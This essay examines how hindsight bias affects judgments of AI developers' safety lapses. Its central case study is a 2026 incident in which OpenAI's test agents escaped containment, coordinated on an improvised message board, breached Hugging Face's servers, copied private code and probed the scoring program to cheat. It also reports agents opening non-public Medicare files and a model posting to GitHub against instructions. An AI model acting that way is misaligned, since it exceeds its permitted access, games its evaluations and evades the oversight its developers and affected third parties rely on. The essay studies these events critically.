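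In the 2022 Supreme Court ruling, three of the four judges concluded that a government order to TEPCO would not have prevented the flooding, so they did not need to decide whether the tsunami was foreseeable. They reasoned that the company would have built a wall to stop the tsunami in the 2008 calculation, and the larger one that came would have flooded the plant anyway. The fourth judge, Mamoru Miura, dissented, arguing that the government should also have required measures such as waterproofing. The majority used their knowledge of the real tsunami, but this was not hindsight bias, because a court has to know what happened to decide whether a precaution would have worked.

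Before that ruling, one panel of the Tokyo High Court had found in January 2021 that the state was not liable, and another had found in February that it was. Every judge in these cases knew about the meltdowns, so that knowledge alone cannot explain why they disagreed. Knowing the outcome may have made all of them more likely to find the tsunami foreseeable, as it did with the mock jurors who judged the Duluth flood, but it did not prevent some courts from clearing the executives.

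## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them.

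OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. It says agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release.

The research organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its own findings on the same day. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored the test.

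Accounts of the motive have changed. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report says much the same. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

METR's report says little about what OpenAI should have known. Three investigators spent six days at the company, and nearly all the records they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's response. So almost everything the public knows about the warnings OpenAI's staff had before the attack comes from OpenAI.

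### Three dates for each incident

OpenAI could have treated a fact as a warning only if somebody there knew it before 11 July, and regulators or the public could have done so only if it was public by then. Accounts of the attack often rely instead on the date something happened, which doesn't show who knew about it by then.

The table gives all three dates for the attack and for related incidents. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions Meta's disclosure.

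| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents use a message board and reach the internet | May | Late May, at least in part | August |
| OpenAI's agents create files on Hugging Face in unrelated work | 26 May | No date given | 26 August |
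| An OpenAI agent opens non-public Medicare files in Australia | 18 June | August | Between August and mid-November |
| OpenAI's agents take control of an internal software service | From 26 June | 5 July | August |
| An alert leads OpenAI to agents probing its research network | 27 June | 27 June | 26 August |
| An OpenAI model posts to public GitHub against instructions | Before 20 July | Probably before 11 July | 20 July |
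| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, with OpenAI's role public on 21 July |
| Meta's models breach outside systems during tests | No date given | By late August | In the weeks after the attack |

The public learned of the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

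### What OpenAI's staff had seen

Four of these incidents could have warned OpenAI. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's report does not say what the team did about it.

The GitHub incident probably came before the attack too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks behaved during limited internal use. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI had told the model to share some results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the model posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access, all before 20 July. It seems unlikely that OpenAI did all that in the nine days after the attack began.

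Earlier models had tended to stop when they reached a restriction, so this behaviour was new and therefore more informative than a fault that every model shows. It also applied to more than one model, since OpenAI had also trained the research model in the July tests for persistence.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. To judge that advice fairly, an investigator would need to know what the staff knew that day, including how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI has not published that number, so outsiders cannot work out how much the alert should have raised the staff's estimate of the danger.

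The strongest evidence came on 5 July, when responders found after an outage that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI traced this to its agents, took the service offline, fixed the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the public internet by another route.

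OpenAI did more than NASA had after the October 2002 foam loss, but it fixed a particular flaw without dealing with the agents' tendency to look for flaws. Its report says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet an internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. This resembles the structural secrecy Vaughan described at NASA.

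The attack would not have happened if OpenAI had kept the tests paused, but that does not show that restarting them was unreasonable. A better criticism is that staff could have read a sample of the agents' messages before the restart, since these were presumably in the service's storage, which OpenAI had preserved on 5 July. This smaller precaution would have been worth taking even if staff thought an attack on another company very unlikely.

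OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That is fair for the May sightings, whose importance may have been hard to see, but too generous for 5 July, when responders already knew that agents had taken unauthorized control of a system.

### Signs that only the investigation found

OpenAI learned of some of the most striking evidence only after the attack. The agent in Australia opened the Medicare files more than three weeks before the attack, but OpenAI did not find out until August. The incident may show that OpenAI's monitoring was poor, but it cannot show that the company ignored a warning.

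The same may be true of the files that agents created on Hugging Face on 26 May. In hindsight they look like a rehearsal, because other agents attacked the same site six weeks later. OpenAI says it has no evidence of a connection, and it does not report that anyone noticed the files at the time.

After the attack, OpenAI searched the research model's training records. It found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings when the proper tools failed, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. This helps explain the attack, but OpenAI found the trend by looking back for behaviour it now knew was important.

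A fact discovered afterwards can still have real predictive value. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, the ratio between the two groups is

(93 ÷ 7) ÷ (198 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved. The earlier trouble in May also began with tasks that agents could not complete because they lacked access to the files they needed. Removing impossible tasks would probably be a useful precaution in future tests. Whether OpenAI should have done so before July depends on when it learned that so many tasks might be impossible, and its report does not give that date.

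OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved its methods for finding such behaviour after studying this attack, so the system should do well on it. A better test would also measure how often the system raises false alarms. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes, so frequent false alarms would stop a lot of harmless work.

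### Risks stated before the attack

METR and OpenAI had each described part of the danger before the attack. On 19 May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) warned that agents often broke rules and behaved deceptively on hard tasks. Agents had cheated in at least 16% of their successful attempts at tasks that required eight hours or more. A decade earlier, OpenAI had published work on "reward hacking", in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.

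Hindsight cannot have influenced these documents, and they show that OpenAI had good reason to expect cheating. They are weaker evidence that anyone should have expected an attack on another company. Suppose every attack of this kind begins with cheating, and 16% of harmless attempts also involve it. The likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.16, or about 6. If the chance that a given attempt leads to an attack is one in a million, learning that the agent cheated raises that chance to about six in a million.

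The number of agents also matters. METR says OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. If 20,000 agents act independently, the chance that at least one starts a board is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. Someone who had watched a few hundred agents might never have seen this behaviour and still been wrong to expect a large test to be safe.

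METR also reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The creators' paper was public by the time of the test, since the agents read it during the test, but METR does not say when the creators made this estimate. Without a date, the estimate cannot be counted as an advance warning.

One of METR's investigators later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her. Her surprise suggests that the public evidence did not make an attack on this scale obvious, even to someone who studies such risks. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen, because she had not seen the May sightings, the 27 June alert or the 5 July investigation.

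Much of the argument over whether the attack was foreseeable depends on what people were supposed to foresee. After 5 July, people could reasonably expect that agents might escape their test environment again, but it was much harder to foresee that hundreds of them would organise a two-day attack on a particular company.

OpenAI attributes the attack to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, which it calls "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been unexpected, but OpenAI had deliberately trained its models to be persistent, and some of its staff had known about the messages since May.

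### How officials and reporters described the warnings

On 16 November, California became the first state to sue OpenAI over the cyberattacks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. The courts have not yet tested these allegations.

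California's case is stronger on what OpenAI knew. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports the allegation that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that it could not reliably contain them. The restart on 7 July, which came before the attack, gives that allegation some support.

Other parts of the case mix up the dates. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports a claim that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. Ignoring signs and missing them are different failures, since a company can ignore only what it has noticed. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* says the complaint also includes an escape on 20 September, which OpenAI detected within minutes, although the run continued for another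 two hours. This episode is evidence about whether OpenAI had fixed its problems by September, not about what it should have foreseen in July.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The difference may support a complaint about secrecy, but the total does not show how many incidents happened before 11 July or how many OpenAI had noticed by then. NPR also says OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If those researchers said so before the attack, that would be much better evidence of a missed warning than the total.

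In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office reports a coalition's view that the attack shows a failure to test and deploy AI responsibly. The coalition is judging the decisions behind the attack directly from the outcome. The office also says that OpenAI "released" the model in July, although OpenAI describes it as an internal model that only a small number of its staff used.

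Axios's article is more careful than its headline, which says OpenAI "saw warning signs weeks before". The text gives dates for the May sightings and the 27 June alert, and reports the findings about training separately. But its opening sentence says OpenAI "failed to act" on warnings, and the article leaves out the repairs of 5 and 6 July. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* distinguishes the date of an escape from the date of its disclosure, noting that AI companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months after they happened.

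Companies can help readers avoid hindsight bias by dating their corrections. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a dated correction records what an organisation knew and when its account changed. Without those dates, readers may assume a company knew in July what it learned in August.

### Similar incidents at other developers

OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. Anthropic and Meta have reported breaches by their own models. METR mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. The Vanguard USA reports that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba tried to upload a file to an outside server during an isolated test.

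If every large developer has had such incidents, the fact that one occurred cannot show which developer is most likely to have a disaster, because its likelihood ratio for comparing them is 1. On this reading, OpenAI can reasonably object when someone treats a single escape as proof that it is more careless than its competitors.

The incidents may also mean that the whole industry was at risk. A fault that every developer shares can't show which one is worst, but it can raise the base rate of accidents for all of them, just as a sticking valve found in every chemical plant would be a good reason to inspect them all. Both readings can therefore be right, and OpenAI's reply addresses only the charge that it was unusually careless.

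The number of incidents each company reports is a poor way to rank them. OpenAI reviewed millions of past records after the attack, and a developer that searches less thoroughly will find fewer incidents. Uneven camera coverage of shuttle launches caused a similar problem for the Columbia investigators. A fair comparison would also need the number of tests each developer ran, how serious the escapes were and how long they took to detect.

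Neither reading was available to the public before 11 July, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed their breaches only after that date. Anthropic's breaches had begun in April. If Anthropic knew about them before July, promptly telling other developers might have given OpenAI a reason to check its own tests more carefully.

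## Judging AI developers' lapses before the outcome is known

Readers of OpenAI's records from before July 2026 now know that its agents later attacked Hugging Face. It is still unknown whether an AI developer will cause the far worse kind of disaster that companies wrote their safety rules to prevent, though critics already treat broken or weakened promises as warnings of such a disaster. Anyone trying to judge these lapses fairly has an advantage over accident investigators, because they can record a judgment before they learn the outcome.

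### What the companies promised

A safety framework is an AI developer's published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic adopted one of the earliest, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the original rules as "if-then" commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to add stricter protections against misuse and theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and a process for updating the framework.

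At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt policies of this kind. The following February, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that most of them had not fully kept the promise.

### Lapses of different weight

Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a short gap in Google's safety documentation in 2026. Google had updated Gemini Deep Think, a system for hard reasoning problems. It first said its evaluations of the earlier model still applied, then added that it had done "additional safety evaluations", which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document that describes a model and its tests. The timing suggested Deep Think had been running on a new model for seven days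 before the card appeared. Google had also released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before publishing that model's safety documentation.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Google tested the new Deep Think before launch or relied on tests of the old model. If it tested the new one, the lapse was a week's delay in paperwork. Relying on the old tests would be much more worrying, because the public would have been using a system whose dangers nobody had measured.

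Elon Musk's company xAI missed its own deadline for a final AI safety framework. In February 2025 it published a draft that, according to Model Republic, consisted largely of placeholders. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reports The Midas Project's finding that the final version was due by 10 May and did not appear. AIChief's *Elon Musk’s xAI Fails to Deliver Promised AI Safety Report* says the company gave no official explanation. In July, xAI released its Grok 4 model without any safety reports, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The fuller framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the May deadline. Model Republic calls it six months late, counting from the Seoul deadline.

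In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework and removed a pledge to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, as PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company says it can't follow its own recommendations for the industry unless others do too, though it has made some commitments that apply if competitors make the same effort.

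Anthropic also gave other reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that could trigger very costly measures or a pause.

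Anthropic revised its policy rather than breaching it. The company had always said that the policy would change, and it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". But some people had taken the pledge as fixed. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees had repeatedly called the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

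Removing a pledge to pause could itself increase the danger, because the pledge might have stopped a risky model, whereas a missed deadline can at most be a sign of danger. But the removal does little to identify the riskiest developer, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from independent experts.

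### Borrowing from the histories of disasters

NASA tolerated foam loss until it lost Columbia, but foam loss predicted very little unless it came from the left bipod ramp. A critic who says that xAI is now tolerating missed deadlines in the same way would need to know which kind of foam loss a missed deadline resembles. That depends on how often developers miss deadlines without causing harm.

Famous disasters are a poor guide to how well lapses predict disaster. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014), a review of the research, reports that hindsight bias tends to be stronger when an outcome is bad, with some evidence that it is also stronger when the outcome is surprising. Disasters are usually both, so people who use them to judge AI developers can overestimate how strongly a lapse predicts disaster, even though they don't know how things will turn out for the developers.

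### Rereading the record after July 2026

Knowing about the July attack can also bias how people judge earlier lapses, and even conduct that was not a lapse. An agreement with California required OpenAI's non-profit foundation to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, about six weeks before the deadline. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* says this met the requirement "just barely" and looked like a public relations move, given the uproar over the company's safety.

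The suspicion may be correct, since the timing is some evidence about the motive. But without the July attack, an appointment six weeks early might have looked like ordinary compliance. A critic who cites the appointment as further evidence of how OpenAI behaves would therefore be counting the attack twice.

Ratings from before the attack provide a check on this kind of rereading. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes its AI safety index about twice a year. Experts read evidence on each company and grade the company in six areas. The table compares the overall scores, which can range from 0 to 4.3, with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

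| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |

The second edition is dated July 2026, but its evidence stops at 3 June, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the results on 7 July, four days before the attack began. Both sets of scores are therefore foresight judgements, made before the attack.

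The July edition recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before doing so widely. That comes fairly close to the events of July, though the agents in the attack were being tested. The same edition ranked OpenAI first of the nine companies for risk assessment, because of its broad range of evaluations and its work with outside testers. A reader who knows about the attack will probably remember only the advice.

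The next step is to compare these scores with ratings from after the attack, but the Institute doesn't seem to have published an edition with later evidence. When it does, a lower score for OpenAI will not be enough to show hindsight bias, because the attack and the investigations that followed are real evidence about the company. Scores also change without such an event. Between the two editions in the table, they moved up or down by an average of 0.22 points, perhaps partly because the Institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score changed by only 0.03.

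A better test is possible because the Institute publishes the evidence its reviewers read. Someone could give the June 2026 file to similar experts who know about the attack, ask them to grade only what is in it, and compare their average for OpenAI with 2.28. With the same file, a large drop would have to come from what the new experts knew or from differences between the two panels. The other companies' scores would help separate those explanations.

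Other ratings published since July don't answer the question. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from the start-up Gray Swan, in which an OpenAI model had the lowest rate of cheating on tests, at 0.8%. The tracker measures how current models behave, which is little evidence of how carefully a company ran its tests in July. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter also appears to sit on the board of OpenAI's foundation. In October, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported a sharp drop in another index, which measures how much AI companies disclose. The drop came between 2024 and 2025, before the summer's incidents, and the researchers had changed their criteria.

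### Defining, forecasting and counting

To judge lapses without these distortions, people should decide what counts as a lapse before they search any company's record. The disagreement over whether xAI was three or six months late shows why. A possible starting point is the set of 65 criteria that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries and used to assess twelve companies' frameworks. A list of lapses could be much shorter, with entries such as "released a major new model without publishing safety test results within 14 days".

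The list should separate revisions from breaches, and record whether a company weakened a promise before or after keeping it became inconvenient. A simple count of broken promises would also make companies that promise very little look safer than a company that promised a great deal and kept most of it. The Future of Life Institute says that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, for example, have published no safety framework, so they have none to break. One solution is to count "no published framework" as an entry.

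The next step is to record probabilities, with dates. A useful forecast specifies an event, a period and a threshold, such as a 3% chance that a developer's models will cause at least ten deaths or $1 billion of damage before the end of 2027. Forecasts should be written down because memory of them is unreliable. In Fischhoff and Beyth's study of President Nixon's trips, people remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

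Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy led to a dispute that a dated forecast could have settled. TheZvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discusses how far the company had broken its promises. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, people disagreed about whether the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had ever had any faith in the old policy. One commenter thought the recollections of two or three people would be quite good evidence. Another pointed to selective reporting, fallible memory and hindsight bias.

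Making an earlier estimate did little to stop Kneer and Skoczeń's participants from changing their minds, but a dated forecast at least lets other people see how much the forecaster's view has changed.

Then somebody has to count the same lapse among developers that have had no serious incident. The Midas Project's finding allows a rough calculation. If most of the sixteen companies had fallen short, at least nine had, or 56%. None of them had caused a disaster on the scale that the frameworks address. Even if every future disaster comes from a company that fell short, the likelihood ratio could be no more than about

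1 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.8

which would raise a 2% risk to about 3.5%. The ceiling applies only to the broad lapse of falling short in some way. Companies that published no policy at all are a smaller group, and that lapse might predict more.

### Changing the ending and hiding the name

Reviewers of an AI incident can also write a second account in which the same events end well, the remedy that Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments support. For the July attack, this account might describe the same tests, alert on 27 June and restart on 7 July, followed by a month in which the agents stayed inside their test environment. If the on-call staff's response on 27 June seems sensible in the second account, the earlier criticism of it probably depended on the outcome.

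The evidence for this step goes back to 1977, when Slovic and Fischhoff gave people descriptions of scientific studies. People who had read the results found them less surprising, and thought them more likely to hold up if the study were repeated, than people who considered the results only as a possibility. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) explains that asking people how a study could have had the opposite result reduced the bias but did not remove it.

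The number of reasons people have to give can also matter. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanna and others that used the war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who had to give two thoughts about a different ending considered that ending more likely, while those who had to give ten considered it less likely, apparently because they struggled to think of so many and took the difficulty as a sign that the ending was implausible. A reviewer should therefore ask for two or three ways the case could have ended well, rather than a long list.

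Munnich and colleagues' own experiments are less encouraging, or at least hard to interpret. They gave 112 online workers and 166 students descriptions of four psychology studies, some with the results and some without. Before rating each study, everyone had to explain how it could have turned out differently. The researchers found little hindsight bias in any group. They suggest that giving these explanations may have removed it, but every group had to give them, so the bias may instead have been too weak to detect.

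No disaster has followed most of the lapses in this section, so a reviewer can reverse the exercise and imagine a bad ending instead of a good one. If a week's delay in publishing Google's model card then looks reckless, the reviewer learns how much of a future verdict might come from the outcome alone.

Where possible, raters should also not be told the developer's name or its later record. Gordon describes a similar exercise in military intelligence. Israeli cadets receive reports like those available before the surprise attack that began the Yom Kippur War in 1973, changed enough to disguise their origin. She writes that, year after year, the cadets fail to predict the war. She heard this from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps and gives no figures, so the evidence is only suggestive. A cadet who put the chance of war at 30% would also count as failing to predict it, though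 that might have been a very good estimate.

Hiding names will be harder with AI developers because there are so few of them. Any specialist would recognise a company that dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Lawyers or auditors from other industries might not, and they could judge how serious a missed deadline or late report was by the standards of their own field. If raters judged each lapse in the month it happened, later events could not influence them, even if they knew which company it was.

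### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasters learn whether their probabilities were any good only if someone scores them. The usual measure is the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 3% scores 0.0009 if nothing happens and 0.9409 if disaster strikes. Someone who said 15% scores 0.0225 or 0.7225.

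Scores mean little when there are only a few forecasts of rare events. Suppose the true risk of a disaster at each of ten developers is 3% a year and the risks are independent. One forecaster says 3% for all ten, and another says 15%. There is a 26% chance that at least one developer has a disaster that year. If that happens, the forecaster who said 15% gets the better total score despite overstating the risk fivefold. After 100 such forecasts, the chance that the worse forecaster is ahead falls to about one in a thousand.

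Forecasters could build a record sooner by also predicting more common events, such as whether a company will publish its test results on time or report that an agent has escaped from a test. That record would show whether their probabilities are generally too high or too low, but it would not prove that they can predict disasters, which may have different causes.

### Imagining a failure in advance

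Some organisations run premortems, in which staff imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. Supporters often cite a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in which people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to have happened. An AI developer could run a premortem before a large test. Staff who imagined that agents had escaped and attacked another company might have thought of impossible tasks or shared message boards as possible causes, and then looked for them.

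The exercise is a poor way to estimate how likely the failure is, because people tend to believe in an outcome more after explaining it. Munnich and colleagues describe a study in which participants explained data showing that risk-taking either helped or harmed firefighters. The participants continued to believe the conclusion after learning that the data were fake. A team that explains an imaginary disaster may likewise overestimate its probability.

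Forecasters should therefore record their probabilities before a premortem. Afterwards, they can revise the figures and say why if the exercise turned up a new fact, such as an untested route to the internet, but not merely because it produced a vivid story.

### Five lapses and one cause

Critics usually present a list of lapses rather than a single one, and a long list can seem conclusive even when each item is weak. The list proves much less if its items share a cause, as with the remarks that the Cali investigators grouped under "hurry".

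In this illustrative example, a developer has a 2% risk of disaster over some period. It then misses a deadline for its framework, releases a model without a safety report, publishes another report late, ignores a safety survey and lets a promised audit lapse. Each lapse has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the five are independent, their ratios multiply:

1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6

Odds of 2 to 98 become about 15.2 to 98, a risk of about 13%. But if all five lapses have the same cause, such as an understaffed safety team, and always occur together, the last four add no information to the first, and the risk is about 3%.

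Most real cases will fall between these extremes. Suppose 60% of developers that go on to have a disaster have an understaffed safety team, compared with 30% of those that don't, so understaffing has a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose also that an understaffed team has an 80% chance of committing each of the five lapses, and a properly staffed team has a 20% chance. A single lapse then has a ratio of about 1.5, as before. All five together make it almost certain that the team is understaffed, but they add no further evidence about whether a disaster will follow, so their combined ratio is just under 2.

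| Assumption | Combined likelihood ratio | Risk, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Five lapses that always occur together | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| Five lapses that are all signs of an understaffed team | 2.0 | 3.9% |
| Five independent lapses | 7.6 | 13.4% |
| Five independent lapses, each with its ratio inflated to 2 | 32 | 39.5% |

The last row shows how hindsight bias could build up over a list of lapses. A reader who slightly overrates each lapse, taking its ratio to be 2 instead of 1.5, ends up estimating three times the risk.

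xAI's lapses in 2025 may well share a cause. The company missed its framework deadline in May and released Grok 4 without safety reports in July, and a year later the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. Someone who accepts that finding should give the individual lapses little separate weight and ask how much more often disasters happen at developers without such a team. Nobody knows this ratio, but it could be well above 2.

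### Objections to the procedure

Statisticians could reasonably object that there are too few developers and too few disasters to estimate any of these ratios. If nine developers went three years without a disaster, that would rule out only annual risks above about 10% per developer, assuming the risks were constant and independent. The procedure can't solve this problem, but it can set limits, as with the Seoul promises, and require people to state the ratio they are assuming. For example, a critic who thinks a late model card makes disaster ten times as likely should be prepared to say that very few safe developers publish late.

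Precautions don't need strong predictions when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, and an outside audit costing $20 million a year would halve the risk. At a yearly risk of 2%, the audit prevents an expected loss of $100 million. At 0.5%, it still prevents $25 million. The audit is therefore worth having even at a developer with no known lapses. Lapses become useful for deciding which developers to audit first when there are too few auditors for all of them.

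High stakes don't always justify a precaution, because some precautions may be dangerous themselves. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. Critics can dispute this by asking how large the company's lead is and what its competitors would do, without claiming that the revision will lead to disaster.

A broken commitment also matters for reasons unrelated to prediction. In The Midas Project's announcement, Jimmy Pham complains of companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises while failing to follow through". Those promises may have led governments to hold back from regulating and employees to join the companies. A critic making this complaint has to show what the company promised and what it did, but not that the lapse predicts disaster. A broken promise probably predicts further broken promises much better than it predicts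 a catastrophe, which is a good reason to want outside enforcement.

Perhaps the most serious worry is that companies will use hindsight bias as an excuse. Any criticism after an accident can be met with the reply that everything looks obvious now. The reply has no force against criticism that people published beforehand. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained about weakened pledges to pause before the July attack, so knowing about it cannot have influenced them. (They made the same complaint about four companies, so it did not single out OpenAI as the likeliest to have an accident.)

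Companies also hold most of the evidence about what they knew. The Institute says it relies mainly on public information and cannot verify companies' claims, so its reviewers could not have considered the message board that OpenAI's staff had seen in May. A company that says its critics are judging it with hindsight should publish the dated alerts, messages and risk estimates that its staff had at the time.
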